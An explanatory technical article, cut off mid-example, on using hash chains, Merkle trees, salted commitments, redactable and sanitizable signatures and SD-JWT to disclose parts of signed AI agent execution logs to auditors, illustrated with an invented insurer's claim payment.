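# Selective Disclosure of AI Execution Records with Redactable Signatures and Zero-Knowledge Proofs

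## What is in a signed execution record, and why hide part of it?

An execution record is the log of one run of an AI system: its inputs, the tools it called, the results they returned, the approvals people gave, and the outputs. Selective disclosure means showing an outsider part of that record in a form that lets them check that the part is genuine. The need arises mainly with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps such as querying a database, sending a message or making a payment. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, usually holds the record and decides who sees how much of it. An auditor here means anyone outside the operator's control who checks what the operator discloses, such as a customer, a court or a government agency.

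An ordinary software log seldom contains what auditors want. For a payment, a traditional log typically records only "payment executed", with no clear link to what the user asked for or who approved it (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*). *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, aims to preserve the whole sequence: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which human it consulted and where the command ran. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents get permission to act, calls for people to be able to trace every consequential action to a human, check that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. All of that requires a detailed record, which will contain much that the operator has good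 reason not to share.

### The fields of an entry

There is no settled format for these records yet. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes one, in which twelve fields are mandatory in every entry (an entry is one logged event, and a field is one item inside it). They are:

- the entry's own identifier and its time
- the agent's identifier and software version
- an identifier for the session
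- the type of action, from a list of seven that includes tool calls, decisions and delegations to other agents
- the details of the action, and its outcome, such as "success" or "denied"
- a trust level from L0 to L4, which grades how firmly the agent's identity has backing from others
- the identifier of the previous entry, and a hash of that entry (a kind of fingerprint, explained below)
- the phase: whether the entry dates from before, during or after the action.

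Sharif's first version, from March 2026, had eleven mandatory fields. In August, Sharif added the phase field as the twelfth, because a log written after a payment cannot show that any check came before it. A signature on the entry is optional.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document submitted for consideration to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit one. A draft expires after at most six months, and the IETF asks readers to cite it only as "work in progress". *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a competing format, built around the messages that an agent exchanges. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a session to form an IETF working group on the subject, but the proposal was refused on 6 July 2026.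 The names of the fields may therefore change. The information in them (who acted, on whose authority, in what order, with what result) is likely to change less, since the competing drafts cover much the same things.

### An insurer's afternoon

An insurer's AI agent might log eight entries in one afternoon while settling a claim. It starts its session (entry 1), reads the claim (2), looks up the client's cover (3), gets approval from a human claims handler (4), pays (5), receives the bank's confirmation (6), writes to the client (7) and closes the session (8). This example is invented, but insurers already work this way. Allianz announced in January 2026 that it was developing agents with the AI company Anthropic for work such as motor and health claims, along with systems that log every decision, rationale and data source. Fully automated processing accounted for 49.7 percent of claims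 in its German pet insurance in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

Entry 5 records a payment of 7,350 euros and has eight fields. The insurer's rules for its agent, called its "policy" here, cap the agent's payments at 10,000 euros. The table shows what four interested outsiders would plausibly need from the entry. The business partner in this case is a reinsurer, which carries part of the insurer's losses.

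| Field in entry 5 | Client | Business partner | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent version | no | no | yes | yes |
| Time | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tool (bank transfer) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Recipient | yes | no | no | yes |
| Amount (7,350 euros) | yes | only that it is at most 10,000 | yes | yes |
| Policy version | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Approval reference | yes | yes | yes | yes |
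| Prompt text | no | no | no | yes |

The client wants to know that the right amount went to the right account and that a person approved it. The partner, who shares the cost of many such claims, only needs to know that the payment was within the cap and approved. The regulator is less interested in this client than in whether the agent follows its rules, so it needs the agent and policy versions and will also want the other seven entries. If the client sues, the court may need all of entry 5, including the prompt text, because the dispute could depend on what information the agent had when it paid. These are reasonable guesses, not legal rules, and a real regulator could demand more.

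The insurer will guard the prompt text most closely. It could contain the client's account of an injury and the insurer's private instructions on when to settle, and a rival could learn from it how to build a similar agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that prompts and responses frequently contain personal data, confidential business information or material under contractual secrecy. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of shared rules for monitoring software, makes the recording of prompts, outputs and system instructions opt-in and attaches a warning about sensitive information to each. That protects people, but a court can't examine a prompt that was never recorded. Sharif takes a middle course by allowing only hashes of inputs and outputs in the log and requiring an operator that wants to retain the originals to store them in a separate system. The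 insurer in the example keeps the values in its record, so it needs a way to show each party only its own column.

### Why a signature covers all or nothing

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, its hash. SHA-256, the function that Sharif prescribes, produces 256 bits, which programs usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always has the same hash, and the smallest change produces an unrelated one: the hash of the single character "1" begins 6b86b273, and that of "2" begins d4735e3a. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the data. (Two programs might write the same entry with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and would then get different hashes. For this reason Sharif also fixes exactly how a program must write an entry out before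 hashing it.)

To sign entry 5, the writer, meaning the party or program that creates and signs the record, hashes the entry and combines the hash with a private key that nobody else holds. In symbols, with *H* for the hash function and *sk* for the private key, the signature is

σ = Sign(*sk*, *H*(entry 5)).

The auditor hashes the entry as received and checks the result against σ with the writer's public key, which anyone may have.

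Suppose the insurer removes the recipient before sending the entry to the reinsurer. The reinsurer hashes seven fields where the writer hashed eight and gets a different value, so the check fails. It would fail in the same way if somebody had changed 7,350 euros to 735, so the reinsurer cannot tell a withheld field from a forged one. The insurer could sign a shortened copy, but the new signature would only show what the insurer is willing to sign now, when the reinsurer needs to know what the entry contained at the time of the payment.

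A valid signature ties the entry to the holder of a key, but it doesn't prove that 7,350 euros left the insurer's account.

### Chains and trees

Signing each entry separately would let the insurer drop one without trace. A hash chain makes that harder because each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone edits the amount in entry 5, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 6. Correcting that copy changes entry 6 and breaks the link to entry 7, so the forger has to rewrite entries 6 through 8 as well. If someone deletes entry 5, entry 6 still contains the missing entry's hash.

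An operator that controls both the log and the signing key can still do that rewriting, and the new chain will look valid. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls from a separate machine and keeps a chain of this kind. It acknowledges that a rewrite of the entire table can be detected only by comparison with a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere. A checkpoint, which is a signed summary of a log at one moment, helps detect rewriting when another party holds a copy. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that signatures authenticate only the entries supplied, so a checkpoint doesn't help with an event that the writer never logged.

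Hash chains also complicate legitimate deletion. When a person invokes the European right to erasure, the operator in Sharif's design destroys the entry's content and replaces it with a notice called a "tombstone". This breaks the link to the next entry, which still holds the hash of the old content. The tombstone therefore stores the old hash, and checking software accepts the break. The tombstone also keeps the old signature, which can no longer be verified because the content it covered is gone.

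A Merkle tree instead combines the hashes in pairs. The writer hashes each of the eight entries, giving *H*₁ to *H*₈. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair: *H*₅ and *H*₆ give *H*₅₆, and *H*₇ and *H*₈ give *H*₇₈. Pairing again gives *H*₁₂₃₄ and *H*₅₆₇₈, and hashing those two together gives a single value at the top, the root. The root depends on every field of every entry, so one signature on it covers all eight entries.

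The insurer can show that entry 5 belongs to the signed record by giving the auditor the entry and three hashes, *H*₆, *H*₇₈ and *H*₁₂₃₄. The auditor hashes the entry to get *H*₅, joins it with *H*₆ to get *H*₅₆, joins that with *H*₇₈, joins the result with *H*₁₂₃₄, and compares the final hash with the signed root. The three hashes total 96 bytes. In Sharif's chain, an auditor with a checkpoint taken at entry 8 would need to see entries 6, 7 and 8 in full to work back to entry 5. The advantage grows with the log because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log of about a thousand entries needs ten hashes. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for Merkle-tree logs of agent actions, cites a result by the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach in which 3 kilobytes of proof are enough for a log of 80 million events.

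A writer can build the same kind of tree over the eight fields of a single entry. The insurer could then show the reinsurer some fields and give only hashes for the rest, and the reinsurer could still compute the correct root. However, this scheme has a flaw.

### Guessing what is behind a hash

Say the insurer hides the amount and passes on its hash. The reinsurer knows that the amount is a whole number of euros from 0 to the policy's cap of 10,000, so there are 10,001 possibilities. It can hash "0", "1", "2" and so on, comparing each result with the hash it received, until it finds the match at 7,350. Sharif's performance notes put one SHA-256 hash at about 0.01 milliseconds on ordinary hardware, so trying every possible amount takes about a tenth of a second. Finding the policy version would be even faster, as there may be only a few dozen.

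Sharif's draft is open to this. It stores the parameters of each tool call as a plain hash, and of a similar hash over an entry's full content it states that it "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". For a long and unpredictable text that is right. For a payment it depends on who is guessing: the hash covers all the parameters together, so a stranger would have to guess the account number too, but someone who already knows the account and the format has only the amount left to find. The draft contains a small accidental demonstration. Its worked example, a transfer of 500 pounds, gives the payment's parameters a hash that begins d4735e3a265e16ee. This is a placeholder, and anyone who tries short inputs will soon discover that it is the hash of the character "2". (The amount needs no guessing there in any case, because the approval entry just before it lists 500 pounds in plain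 text as a cost estimate.)

The cure is a salt, a random value that the writer hashes together with the field. In place of *H*(7350) the record then holds

*c* = *H*(salt ‖ 7350),

where ‖ means that the one is written directly after the other. To test a guess at the amount, the reinsurer would now have to guess the salt as well, and a salt of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. OpenWallet Foundation Labs, which hosts open-source software for digital credentials, gives 128 bits as the minimum in its guide to RFC 9901, an IETF standard for signed data with hideable fields, and adds that software must draw salts unpredictably and never use one twice. Reuse would do real damage. Two payments of the same amount under the same salt would have the same hash, and once the insurer had revealed the salt for one payment, the other would be open to guessing again.

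The value *c* is a commitment. It hides the amount as long as the salt stays secret. It also binds the writer, who would have to find a second input with the same hash to claim later that the amount was 735. To open the commitment, the insurer reveals the salt and the amount, and the auditor hashes them and compares the result with *c*. *Mandato* (2026), a system that holds agents to digitally signed mandates, combines most of these parts in one log: commitments for sensitive values, a hash chain through the entries, and checkpoints that are Merkle roots over batches of entries.

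A redactable signature lets the insurer hide some fields while the signature from that afternoon stays valid for the rest. A zero-knowledge proof lets the insurer prove a statement about the fields without showing any of them, for example that the amount in entry 5 is at most 10,000 euros.

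## How does a redactable signature work?

A redactable signature lets someone without the signing key remove permitted parts of a signed message. If the regulator asks about entry 5 a year after the payment, a clerk can remove the recipient and the prompt text, and the regulator can still check the other six fields against the original signature.

Kissel, in *Policy-Based Redactable Signatures*, describes a simple way to get this effect from ordinary signatures. The writer picks a random number *r* for the entry and signs each field *m*ᵢ on its own, together with *r* and the field's position *i*:

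σᵢ = Sign(*sk*, *r* ‖ *i* ‖ *m*ᵢ).

To redact the recipient, the clerk deletes that field and its signature. The shared *r* shows that the fields belong to the same payment. Without it, someone could combine the amount from one payment with the approval from another, and every signature would still verify. The drawback is that eight fields need eight signatures.

### Origins

In a series of talks, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest proposed signature schemes that would permit "forgeries" of kinds chosen in advance, according to *Sanitizable Signatures* by Ateniese, Chou and colleagues. Two groups then worked out, almost simultaneously, the case where the permitted change is removing parts of the signed message.

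Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng presented "content extraction signatures" in 2001. Alice signs a document, its owner Bob extracts some portions, and Cathy checks that these came from Alice without seeing the rest. They built four schemes, each designed to need less computation or less data than signing every portion separately. Alice can also attach a policy that limits what Bob may extract, which makes it harder to quote her out of context.

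Johnson, Molnar, Song and Wagner followed in 2002. *On Structural Signatures for Tree Data Structures* (Samelin, Pöhls and colleagues, 2012) credits them with coining the term "redactable signature". Johnson and colleagues built one scheme for text, from which the holder can remove any parts, and another for sets, which lets anyone derive a signature on a subset or on the union of two signed sets. They also proved that a scheme that let outsiders add up signed whole numbers could not be secure, so an insurer can't use this approach to turn signed payments into a signed total.

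### Four algorithms and a set of rules

Later schemes dealt with lists, sets, trees and graphs, each with its own definitions. Derler, Pöhls and colleagues (2015), in *A General Framework for Redactable Signatures and New Constructions*, replaced these with one definition for any kind of data. It has four algorithms:

- KeyGen(λ) produces a secret key *sk* and a public key *pk*. The number λ sets the level of security.
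- Sign(*sk*, *M*, ADM) produces a signature σ on the message *M*, and possibly some helper data, *red*.
- Redact(*pk*, σ, *M*, MOD, *red*) produces a shortened message *M*′ with a signature σ′ that fits it.
- Verify(*pk*, σ, *M*) returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is not.

ADM, short for "admissible", is the set of rules for permitted redactions, which the writer sets when signing. MOD is what someone wants to remove. In the simplest case both are sets of fields, and Redact proceeds only if MOD ⊆ ADM ⊆ *M*. The result, *M*′, is *M* without the fields in MOD. The insurer's software might put the agent version, tool, recipient and prompt text in ADM. The clerk then sets MOD to the recipient and the prompt text. If the clerk tries to remove the approval reference, Redact returns an error, and if the clerk deletes it by hand, Verify returns 0.

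Redact takes the public key, not the secret key. If *red* is empty, anyone who holds the entry can redact it, including the reinsurer when it passes the entry on. The writer can also use a scheme that requires *red*, which is often faster, and give *red* only to chosen people. Derler and colleagues also assume that anyone can work out ADM from a valid message and its signature, so the regulator can see which removals the writer allowed.

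### Removing two fields from entry 5

A Merkle tree brings the cost down to one signature. The eight fields of entry 5 are the agent version (1), time (2), tool (3), recipient (4), amount (5), policy version (6), approval reference (7) and prompt text (8). The writer draws a salt *s*ᵢ for each and computes *h*ᵢ = *H*(*s*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ). It then combines these eight hashes in pairs, as it did with whole entries, until it reaches a root *R*, and signs that:

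σ = Sign(*sk*, *R*).

For the regulator, the clerk deletes the recipient and the prompt text, along with their salts, and replaces them with the hashes *h*₄ and *h*₈. If the clerk left in the recipient's salt, the regulator could test guesses at the recipient by hashing them. The regulator receives six opened fields with their salts, two 32-byte hashes, and σ. It hashes the six fields, joins *h*₃ with the supplied *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and joins *h*₇ with the supplied *h*₈ to get *h*₇₈. The opened fields alone give *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆. Two more levels of hashing give *R*, and the regulator checks σ against it.

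How many hashes the clerk must supply depends on where the gaps fall, since one hash can stand for a whole hidden branch.

| Disclosure | Opened fields | Hashes supplied | Size of hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | all eight | none | 0 bytes |
| Regulator | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | *h*₄, *h*₈ | 64 bytes |
| Amount alone | 5 | *h*₆, *h*₇₈, *h*₁₂₃₄ | 96 bytes |
| Client | 2, 4, 5, 7 | *h*₁, *h*₃, *h*₆, *h*₈ | 128 bytes |
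| Reinsurer | 2, 6, 7 | *h*₁, *h*₃₄, *h*₅, *h*₈ | 128 bytes |

The reinsurer's row is incomplete, because redaction can only show the amount or hide it and cannot prove that it is within the cap.

Johnson and colleagues built their scheme for text on such a tree and also saved space on the salts. As Kissel explains, they derive all the salts from a single seed, using a second tree that is computed from the root down. The seed produces two random-looking values, each of those produces two more, and after three steps there are eight salts. An unredacted entry then needs to include only the seed, which is 16 bytes long if each salt is. After the redaction for the regulator, the clerk withholds the seed and supplies four values from lower in the tree: one that yields salts 1 and 2, salt 3 itself, one that yields salts 5 and 6, and salt 7. These take 64 bytes, compared with 96 for six separate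 salts, and nobody can use them to compute the salts of the recipient or the prompt text. RFC 9901 also relies on salted hashes under an ordinary signature.

The regulator can see that two of the eight fields, those in positions 4 and 8, are missing. Anyone who knows the entry's layout can tell which fields were removed.

### Hiding how many fields there were

Derler and colleagues wanted to conceal even that. They use a cryptographic accumulator, which condenses a whole set into one short value and provides, for each member, a short proof that it belongs to the set. (They call this proof a "witness", a word with another meaning in work on zero-knowledge proofs.)

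The idea is easiest to see in the RSA accumulator, one of several that would do. The writer turns each field into a prime number, giving *p*₁ to *p*₈. It takes a public number *g*, a random number ρ and a large modulus *N* that outsiders cannot factor, and computes

acc = *g*^(ρ · *p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*₈) mod *N*.

The membership proof for the amount, *w*₅, is the same expression without *p*₅. The regulator checks it by raising *w*₅ to the power *p*₅ and comparing the result with acc. Forging a proof for a false amount would require extracting a root modulo *N*, and nobody knows a practical way to do that without the factors of *N*. The random ρ acts as a salt and prevents guessing at the hidden fields.

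The writer signs acc together with a list of the fields that must stay. The clerk redacts the entry by deleting the recipient, the prompt text and their membership proofs. The regulator receives the six remaining fields, their membership proofs, acc and the signature. The regulator cannot tell from these whether any fields were removed, or how many.

This takes more space than the tree. With a 2,048-bit modulus, acc and six membership proofs take up 1,792 bytes, compared with the 64 bytes of hashes above. Some accumulators, including this one, allow a single proof for all the remaining fields, which reduces the total to 512 bytes however many fields there are. Kissel notes that turning data into primes takes a lot of computation, while accumulators built from pairings (a different kind of mathematics) tend to need large keys.

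A set has no order, which is fine for labelled fields but not for the eight entries of the afternoon, because the approval in entry 4 has to come before the payment in entry 5. Numbering the entries would again reveal the gaps left by removed entries. Derler and colleagues instead draw a random number for each entry and give each entry its own accumulator, which contains the random numbers of that entry and all earlier ones. If the insurer discloses only entries 4 and 5, the regulator checks that entry 4's random number is in entry 5's accumulator. Nobody can show the reverse, so the order is certain, though the regulator can't tell how many entries came before, between or after. The size of the signature grows with the square of the number of entries in the basic scheme, but only in proportion to that number with a suitable accumulator.

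### What the guarantees mean

Cryptographers define such properties as games against an imaginary attacker with limited computing time. A scheme has the property if no such attacker can beat chance by more than a negligible amount, written ε(λ). An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of λ.

In the game for unforgeability, the attacker knows the public key and may ask for signatures on as many messages as it likes, each with rules of its choice. Let *Q* be the set of all those messages and everything that the rules permit people to make from them by redaction. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature τ on some message *F* outside *Q*. The scheme is unforgeable if

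Pr[Verify(*pk*, τ, *F*) = 1 and *F* ∉ *Q*] ≤ ε(λ).

This prevents an attacker who does not have *sk* from changing 7,350 euros to 735, removing a field that the writer fixed, or mixing fields from two payments.

For privacy, the attacker submits two messages and a redaction for each, such that the same text remains. One might be entry 5 with the client's account as recipient and the other entry 5 with a stranger's account, where the redaction removes the recipient from both. A coin toss *b* decides which of the two the game signs and redacts. The attacker sees the result and makes a guess *d*. The scheme is private if

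Pr[*d* = *b*] ≤ ½ + ε(λ).

Small details matter in such definitions. Derler and colleagues had to revise their paper in March 2016 because the privacy game lacked an abort condition.

Transparency here means that only the signer and the redactor can tell whether anything was removed. The attacker submits a message and a redaction. If *b* = 0, the game signs the full message and then redacts it. If *b* = 1, it signs the shortened message from scratch. The attacker must guess which happened, and the condition on Pr[*d* = *b*] is the same as for privacy.

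A transparent scheme is always private. A fresh signature on the shortened entry is made without using the recipient, so it can't carry any information about it, and neither can a redacted signature that looks just like a fresh one. Brzuska, Busch and colleagues prove this in *Redactable Signatures for Tree-Structured Data*. Suppose somebody could win the privacy game with probability ½ + δ. An attacker on transparency secretly picks one of that person's two messages at random, submits it to the transparency game and gives the person the resulting signature. If the person names the right message, the attacker says "redacted", and otherwise "fresh". When the signature is redacted, the attacker is right with probability ½ + δ. When it is fresh, the person can only guess, so the attacker is right half the time. Overall the attacker succeeds with probability ½ + δ/2, which a transparent scheme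 does not allow.

A private scheme isn't necessarily transparent. Brzuska and colleagues show this by adding one bit to the signature of any private scheme. Sign sets the bit to one value and Redact sets it to the other. The bit contains no information about the removed text, so the scheme stays private, but anyone can read it and see that the text was redacted.

The Merkle scheme has neither property. An attacker can submit one entry with seven fields and another with the same seven plus an eighth, which is then removed. The remaining fields are identical, but only the second entry comes with a hash for a missing field, so the attacker can tell them apart. *Redactable vs. Sanitizable Signatures* (Samelin, Pöhls and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes strong privacy, as defined above, from weak privacy, where outsiders may see the position of each gap but learn nothing about its content.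 With good salts, the Merkle scheme provides weak privacy.

The three games do not cover another weakness. The client and the regulator receive the same root and signature, so they can tell that their copies come from the same entry and combine them. Together they would know every field except the prompt text. Unlinkability would prevent this matching, but Derler and colleagues chose not to require it, arguing that almost all real documents contain identifiers that link them anyway. Entry 5 contains such an identifier in its approval reference.

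### How an informal scheme failed

In 2008 Kundu and Bertino proposed a signature for data arranged as a tree, such as a medical file with a branch for each hospital. They wanted a database to be able to remove branches without revealing that it had done so, but they did not define their security goals formally. Their method gives each node two numbers, one for when a walk through the tree first reaches the node and one for when it last leaves. Together, the two numbers determine the node's place in the tree. Consecutive numbers would reveal gaps where branches had been removed, so the method uses random numbers sorted into the right order.

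Brzuska and colleagues showed that sorting the random numbers can reveal a removal. If a root has two children and the left one is removed, the right child keeps its number, which was the larger of two random numbers. That number is above the average value of the smaller one with a probability of at least ¾. If the signer had signed the tree without a left child from the start, the probability would be ½. With only one signature, an attacker who guesses "redacted" whenever the number is above that average will be right at least five times in eight.

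Samelin and colleagues collected further flaws. The original scheme gives the recipient a hash of the whole tree, so a recipient can detect pruning by hashing the tree they received and comparing the two hashes. The newest version fixes this by no longer tying each node's signature to that hash, but this creates a worse flaw. Anyone can now combine nodes from two trees signed with the same key into a tree that nobody signed but that has a valid signature.

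*Redactable Signatures for Independent Removal of Structure and Content*, by Samelin, Pöhls and colleagues, identifies a flaw in Kundu and Bertino's scheme that would be serious in an agent's log. Suppose a claims agent delegates a task to a payments agent, which then calls the transfer tool. Someone can remove the payments agent's node, and the numbers on the other two nodes will still be consistent. The record then shows the claims agent calling the transfer tool itself, with a valid signature. Whether this counts as a forgery depends on what the signer meant to allow, which can't be settled without a definition.

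Brzuska and colleagues' scheme signs every link between parent and child and the order of every two siblings. Entry 5, as a root with eight fields, would need 37 signatures: 8 for the links, 28 for the pairs and one for the root. When the clerk removes the recipient, he also removes the signatures for one link and seven pairs. The remaining signatures are exactly those a seven-field entry would have had from the start, so the scheme is transparent. It is also slow. Samelin and colleagues needed about 56 seconds to sign their tallest binary tree this way on a 2.4 GHz laptop, compared with about 5 seconds using Kundu and Bertino's method. They then proposed a scheme that keeps the two numbers per node but leaves them unsorted and protects their order with a redactable signature for lists. It also lets the signer decide whether anyone may remove a node from the middle.

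### The conflict with auditing

In the privacy and transparency games, the attacker is the recipient of the message, and the redactor is assumed to have a good reason for redacting. In an audit, however, the insurer decides what to remove, and it may have something to hide.

Suppose the payment record had a ninth field with the warning "recipient's account is on a fraud list", and the writer had left it removable. Under the Merkle scheme, the regulator would see a gap and could ask about it. Under a transparent scheme, the insurer can remove the warning and the remaining fields will verify exactly as a complete entry would. The regulator can't detect the removal, because the scheme comes with a proof that nobody can tell the redacted entry from a complete one.

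There is still a case for transparency. Brzuska and colleagues give the example of a health record with a visible gap where an HIV test result would be, which tells the reader that the patient took the test. Derler and colleagues go further and argue that visible gaps defeat the purpose of redactable signatures, which is to protect privacy. But Ateniese and colleagues describe a situation closer to an audit. When a government agency releases a document under the US Freedom of Information Act, the public would probably want to know which parts the agency could have altered.

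For execution records, visible gaps seem the better default. Brzuska and colleagues consider privacy without transparency sufficient when the recipient expects a redacted document, as an auditor does. Much of what a gap reveals also depends on the format. If an entry has a field for fraud warnings only when there was a warning, a gap there reveals the warning. If every entry has the field and the writer enters "none" when there was no warning, a gap shows only that the insurer withheld the value. The writer has to salt "none" like any other value.

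### Fields that nobody may remove

An auditor has some protection even under a transparent scheme if the writer fixes certain fields so that they can't be removed. In the accumulator scheme of Derler and colleagues, the signature covers the list of fixed fields, and verification fails if any of them is missing. The insurer's software could fix the time, amount, policy version and approval reference in every payment. The regulator would always see those four fields, though it still wouldn't know what else the entry had contained. The regulator could also refuse any entry whose rules allow those fields to be removed.

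Kissel allows more flexible rules. The writer attaches a condition that every redacted version must meet, such as showing the amount and either the approval reference or the reason for paying without approval. A redactor can also tighten the condition, so the insurer could stop the reinsurer from removing the policy version before passing the entry on. In tests, signing and verifying were only slightly slower than in Derler and colleagues' scheme for sets, but Kissel concludes that redactable signatures in general still need to become faster.

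The writer must choose the fixed fields when signing, before anyone knows what a dispute will be about. Fixed fields also bind only people who lack the signing key. An insurer that controls the key can sign a new version of entry 5 without the warning field, and the new signature will be valid. As with a rewritten hash chain, only a checkpoint held by another party can expose the replacement. Detecting missing entries requires other methods.

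### Replacing text, and proving who did it

A sanitizable signature, which Ateniese and colleagues introduced in 2005, lets a party chosen by the signer replace text as well as remove it. This party, called the "censor", has a separate pair of keys. The signer marks the parts that may change, and the censor can put anything into them and update the signature, but cannot change the rest. This is useful when deletion would remove too much information. A cancer study might need the time between a patient's treatments but not the dates, so a hospital could shift all the dates by the same amount. The censor can also undo a change later, whereas nobody can recover the original signature from a redacted one.

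The same freedom is dangerous in an audit. If the amount in entry 5 were changeable, the censor could turn 7,350 euros into 735 and the signature would still be valid. An insurer could reasonably use a sanitizable signature to replace a client's name with a case number, but it would be a poor choice for anything the auditor wants to check.

Samelin and colleagues proved that redactable and sanitizable signatures are different. An unforgeable redactable scheme cannot serve as a sanitizable one, because any replacement of text would count as a forgery. To convert a sanitizable scheme into a redactable one, the signer gives everyone the censor's key, and Verify accepts a changed part only if it is now blank. This works only if the sanitizable scheme lets outsiders detect which parts have changed, and it gives weak privacy at best, because the blanks are visible.

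Auditors might want to borrow accountability from sanitizable signatures, which let the signer prove to a court that the censor, and not the signer, produced a given version. Ordinary redactable signatures lack this because anyone may redact. *Accountable Redactable Signatures* (Pöhls and Samelin, 2015) combines a redactable scheme, which ensures that people can only remove content, with a sanitizable scheme, which ties each removal to a party with its own key.

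Their construction is either transparent or publicly accountable, depending on the parts it uses. If it is transparent, outsiders can't tell who made a given version, and a court can find out only if the signer supplies a proof, which requires the signer's secret key. A signer who claims to have lost the key can block the inquiry. *Non-Interactive Public Accountability for Sanitizable Signatures* (Brzuska, Poehls and Samelin, 2012) introduced public accountability, which lets anyone run a program called Detect on the signature to learn whether the signer or the other party is responsible. No scheme can offer both properties, since an attacker in the transparency game could run Detect and win every time. An auditor who can't count on the signer's help needs public accountability.

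"Invisibility" is the property that outsiders can't see which parts of a signed message can be changed. Beck, Camenisch and colleagues, in *Practical Strongly Invisible and Strongly Accountable Sanitizable Signatures*, criticise an earlier definition of it for not considering dishonest signers.

How useful accountability is depends on who holds the two keys. If the insurer's logging software signs entry 5 and its legal department redacts it, the regulator can learn from Detect only that some part of the insurer was responsible. Accountability is more useful when a record passes through several organisations. For example, the company that supplies the agent might sign the record and the insurer might redact it for the reinsurer. If the regulator later finds the approval reference missing, the supplier can show that it did not remove the reference.

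## How do AI agent logs hide single fields today?

Proposals for hiding single fields in agent logs use ordinary signatures and salted hashes rather than specialised redactable schemes. The closest thing to a common method is SD-JWT (Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens), which became an IETF standard, RFC 9901, in November 2025. A JSON Web Token is a signed piece of JSON, a text format that much web software uses to exchange data, and it typically holds facts about a person. Several designs from 2026 apply SD-JWT, or something close to it, to AI agent logs, but working software for hiding single fields is scarce.

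### Salted digests in SD-JWT

In the method of Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, the signer replaces each hideable field with a hash, called a digest. For the amount in entry 5, the writer draws a 128-bit salt and puts it in a list with the field's name and value:

`["nT4kq0ZrW8sYb2LxVh7e5g","amount",7350]`

The writer encodes this list as a string of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, called the field's "disclosure". The writer hashes the disclosure with SHA-256, adds the digest to a list named `_sd` in the entry, and shuffles or sorts `_sd` so that a digest's position doesn't reveal which field it came from. It then signs the entry and gives it to the operator with all the disclosures.

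The insurer shows the amount by sending its disclosure and hides the amount by leaving the disclosure out. The auditor checks the signature, hashes each disclosure and looks for the hash in `_sd`. If the insurer has changed 7350 to 735, the hash matches nothing in the list and the auditor must reject the entry.

This fits the definition of a redactable signature by Derler and colleagues. The fields that the writer turns into digests are the removable ones (ADM), the disclosures are the helper data (*red*), and redacting a field means deleting its disclosure, which requires no key. Nobody can remove a field that the writer left in plain text. There is no tree, so the insurer always sends all eight digests, at 43 characters each. The regulator gets six disclosures and sees two digests with no matching disclosure. The hashes also hide the field names, but these can again be inferred from the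 entry's layout.

Fett and colleagues state two security goals informally: an auditor learns nothing about an undisclosed field beyond what the disclosed ones imply, and an operator can't alter a field unnoticed. They do not define these goals as security games or prove that the method meets them. With good salts, the method should provide weak privacy, like the Merkle scheme, and for the same reasons it lacks strong privacy, transparency and unlinkability unless the writer takes further measures. The standard's way to achieve unlinkability is to sign a batch of copies, one for each recipient, each with fresh salts. That suits identity credentials better than logs, because two auditors of a log may need to confirm that they are looking at the same payment.

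The writer's signature doesn't determine which disclosures are sent with the entry. The reinsurer could drop the approval reference before passing the entry on, and the entry would still verify. To prevent this, the holder can add a second signature over a hash of the entry and the chosen disclosures, together with the intended recipient and a one-time value. An insurer that had to sign its disclosures this way couldn't later claim to have shown the regulator a field that it withheld.

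### Entry 5 as an Agent Action Capsule

*Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026), an Internet-Draft from June, is the most detailed attempt to apply this method to agent logs. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) defines a Capsule as a signed record of one agent action. It contains the verdict on the action (such as executed, blocked or denied), the checks that software ran beforehand, the effect, and a flag for human involvement. SCITT is an IETF working group on signed statements about supply chains. Without the June draft, an operator can only show or withhold a whole Capsule.

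Entry 5 only partly fits this format. The agent version, time, tool and approval reference each have a rough counterpart, but the June draft lists no field for the amount, the recipient or the prompt text. The amount and recipient would enter the record only through a digest of the payment request. The cap of 10,000 euros would appear as a "constraint record", which names a check and gives its result.

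To hide the agent version, which the format calls `developer`, the writer goes through these steps:

1. It draws 16 random bytes as a salt and writes them as 22 characters.
2. It forms the list `[salt, "developer", "claims-agent 3.1"]`.
3. It writes the list out in a fixed form, hashes it with SHA-256 and encodes the digest in 43 characters.
4. It deletes `developer` from the record and adds the digest to the `_sd` list of the same part of the record.
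5. It can add decoys, which are hashes of random bytes that it does not keep.
6. It sorts each `_sd` list, so that the order reveals nothing.
7. It computes the record's identifier over this version, digests included, and signs the record.

To hide a constraint record, the writer leaves a placeholder with the digest in its position. In shortened form, entry 5 then looks like this:

```
{
  "action_id": "claim-entry-5",
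  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T14:32:00Z",
  "operator": "example-insurer",
  "_sd_alg": "sha-256",
  "_sd": ["<decoy>", "<digest of developer>"],
  "disposition": {
    "human_disposed": true,
    "_sd": ["<digest of authority>", "<decoy>"]
  },
  "effect": {
    "request_digest": "<digest of the payment request>",
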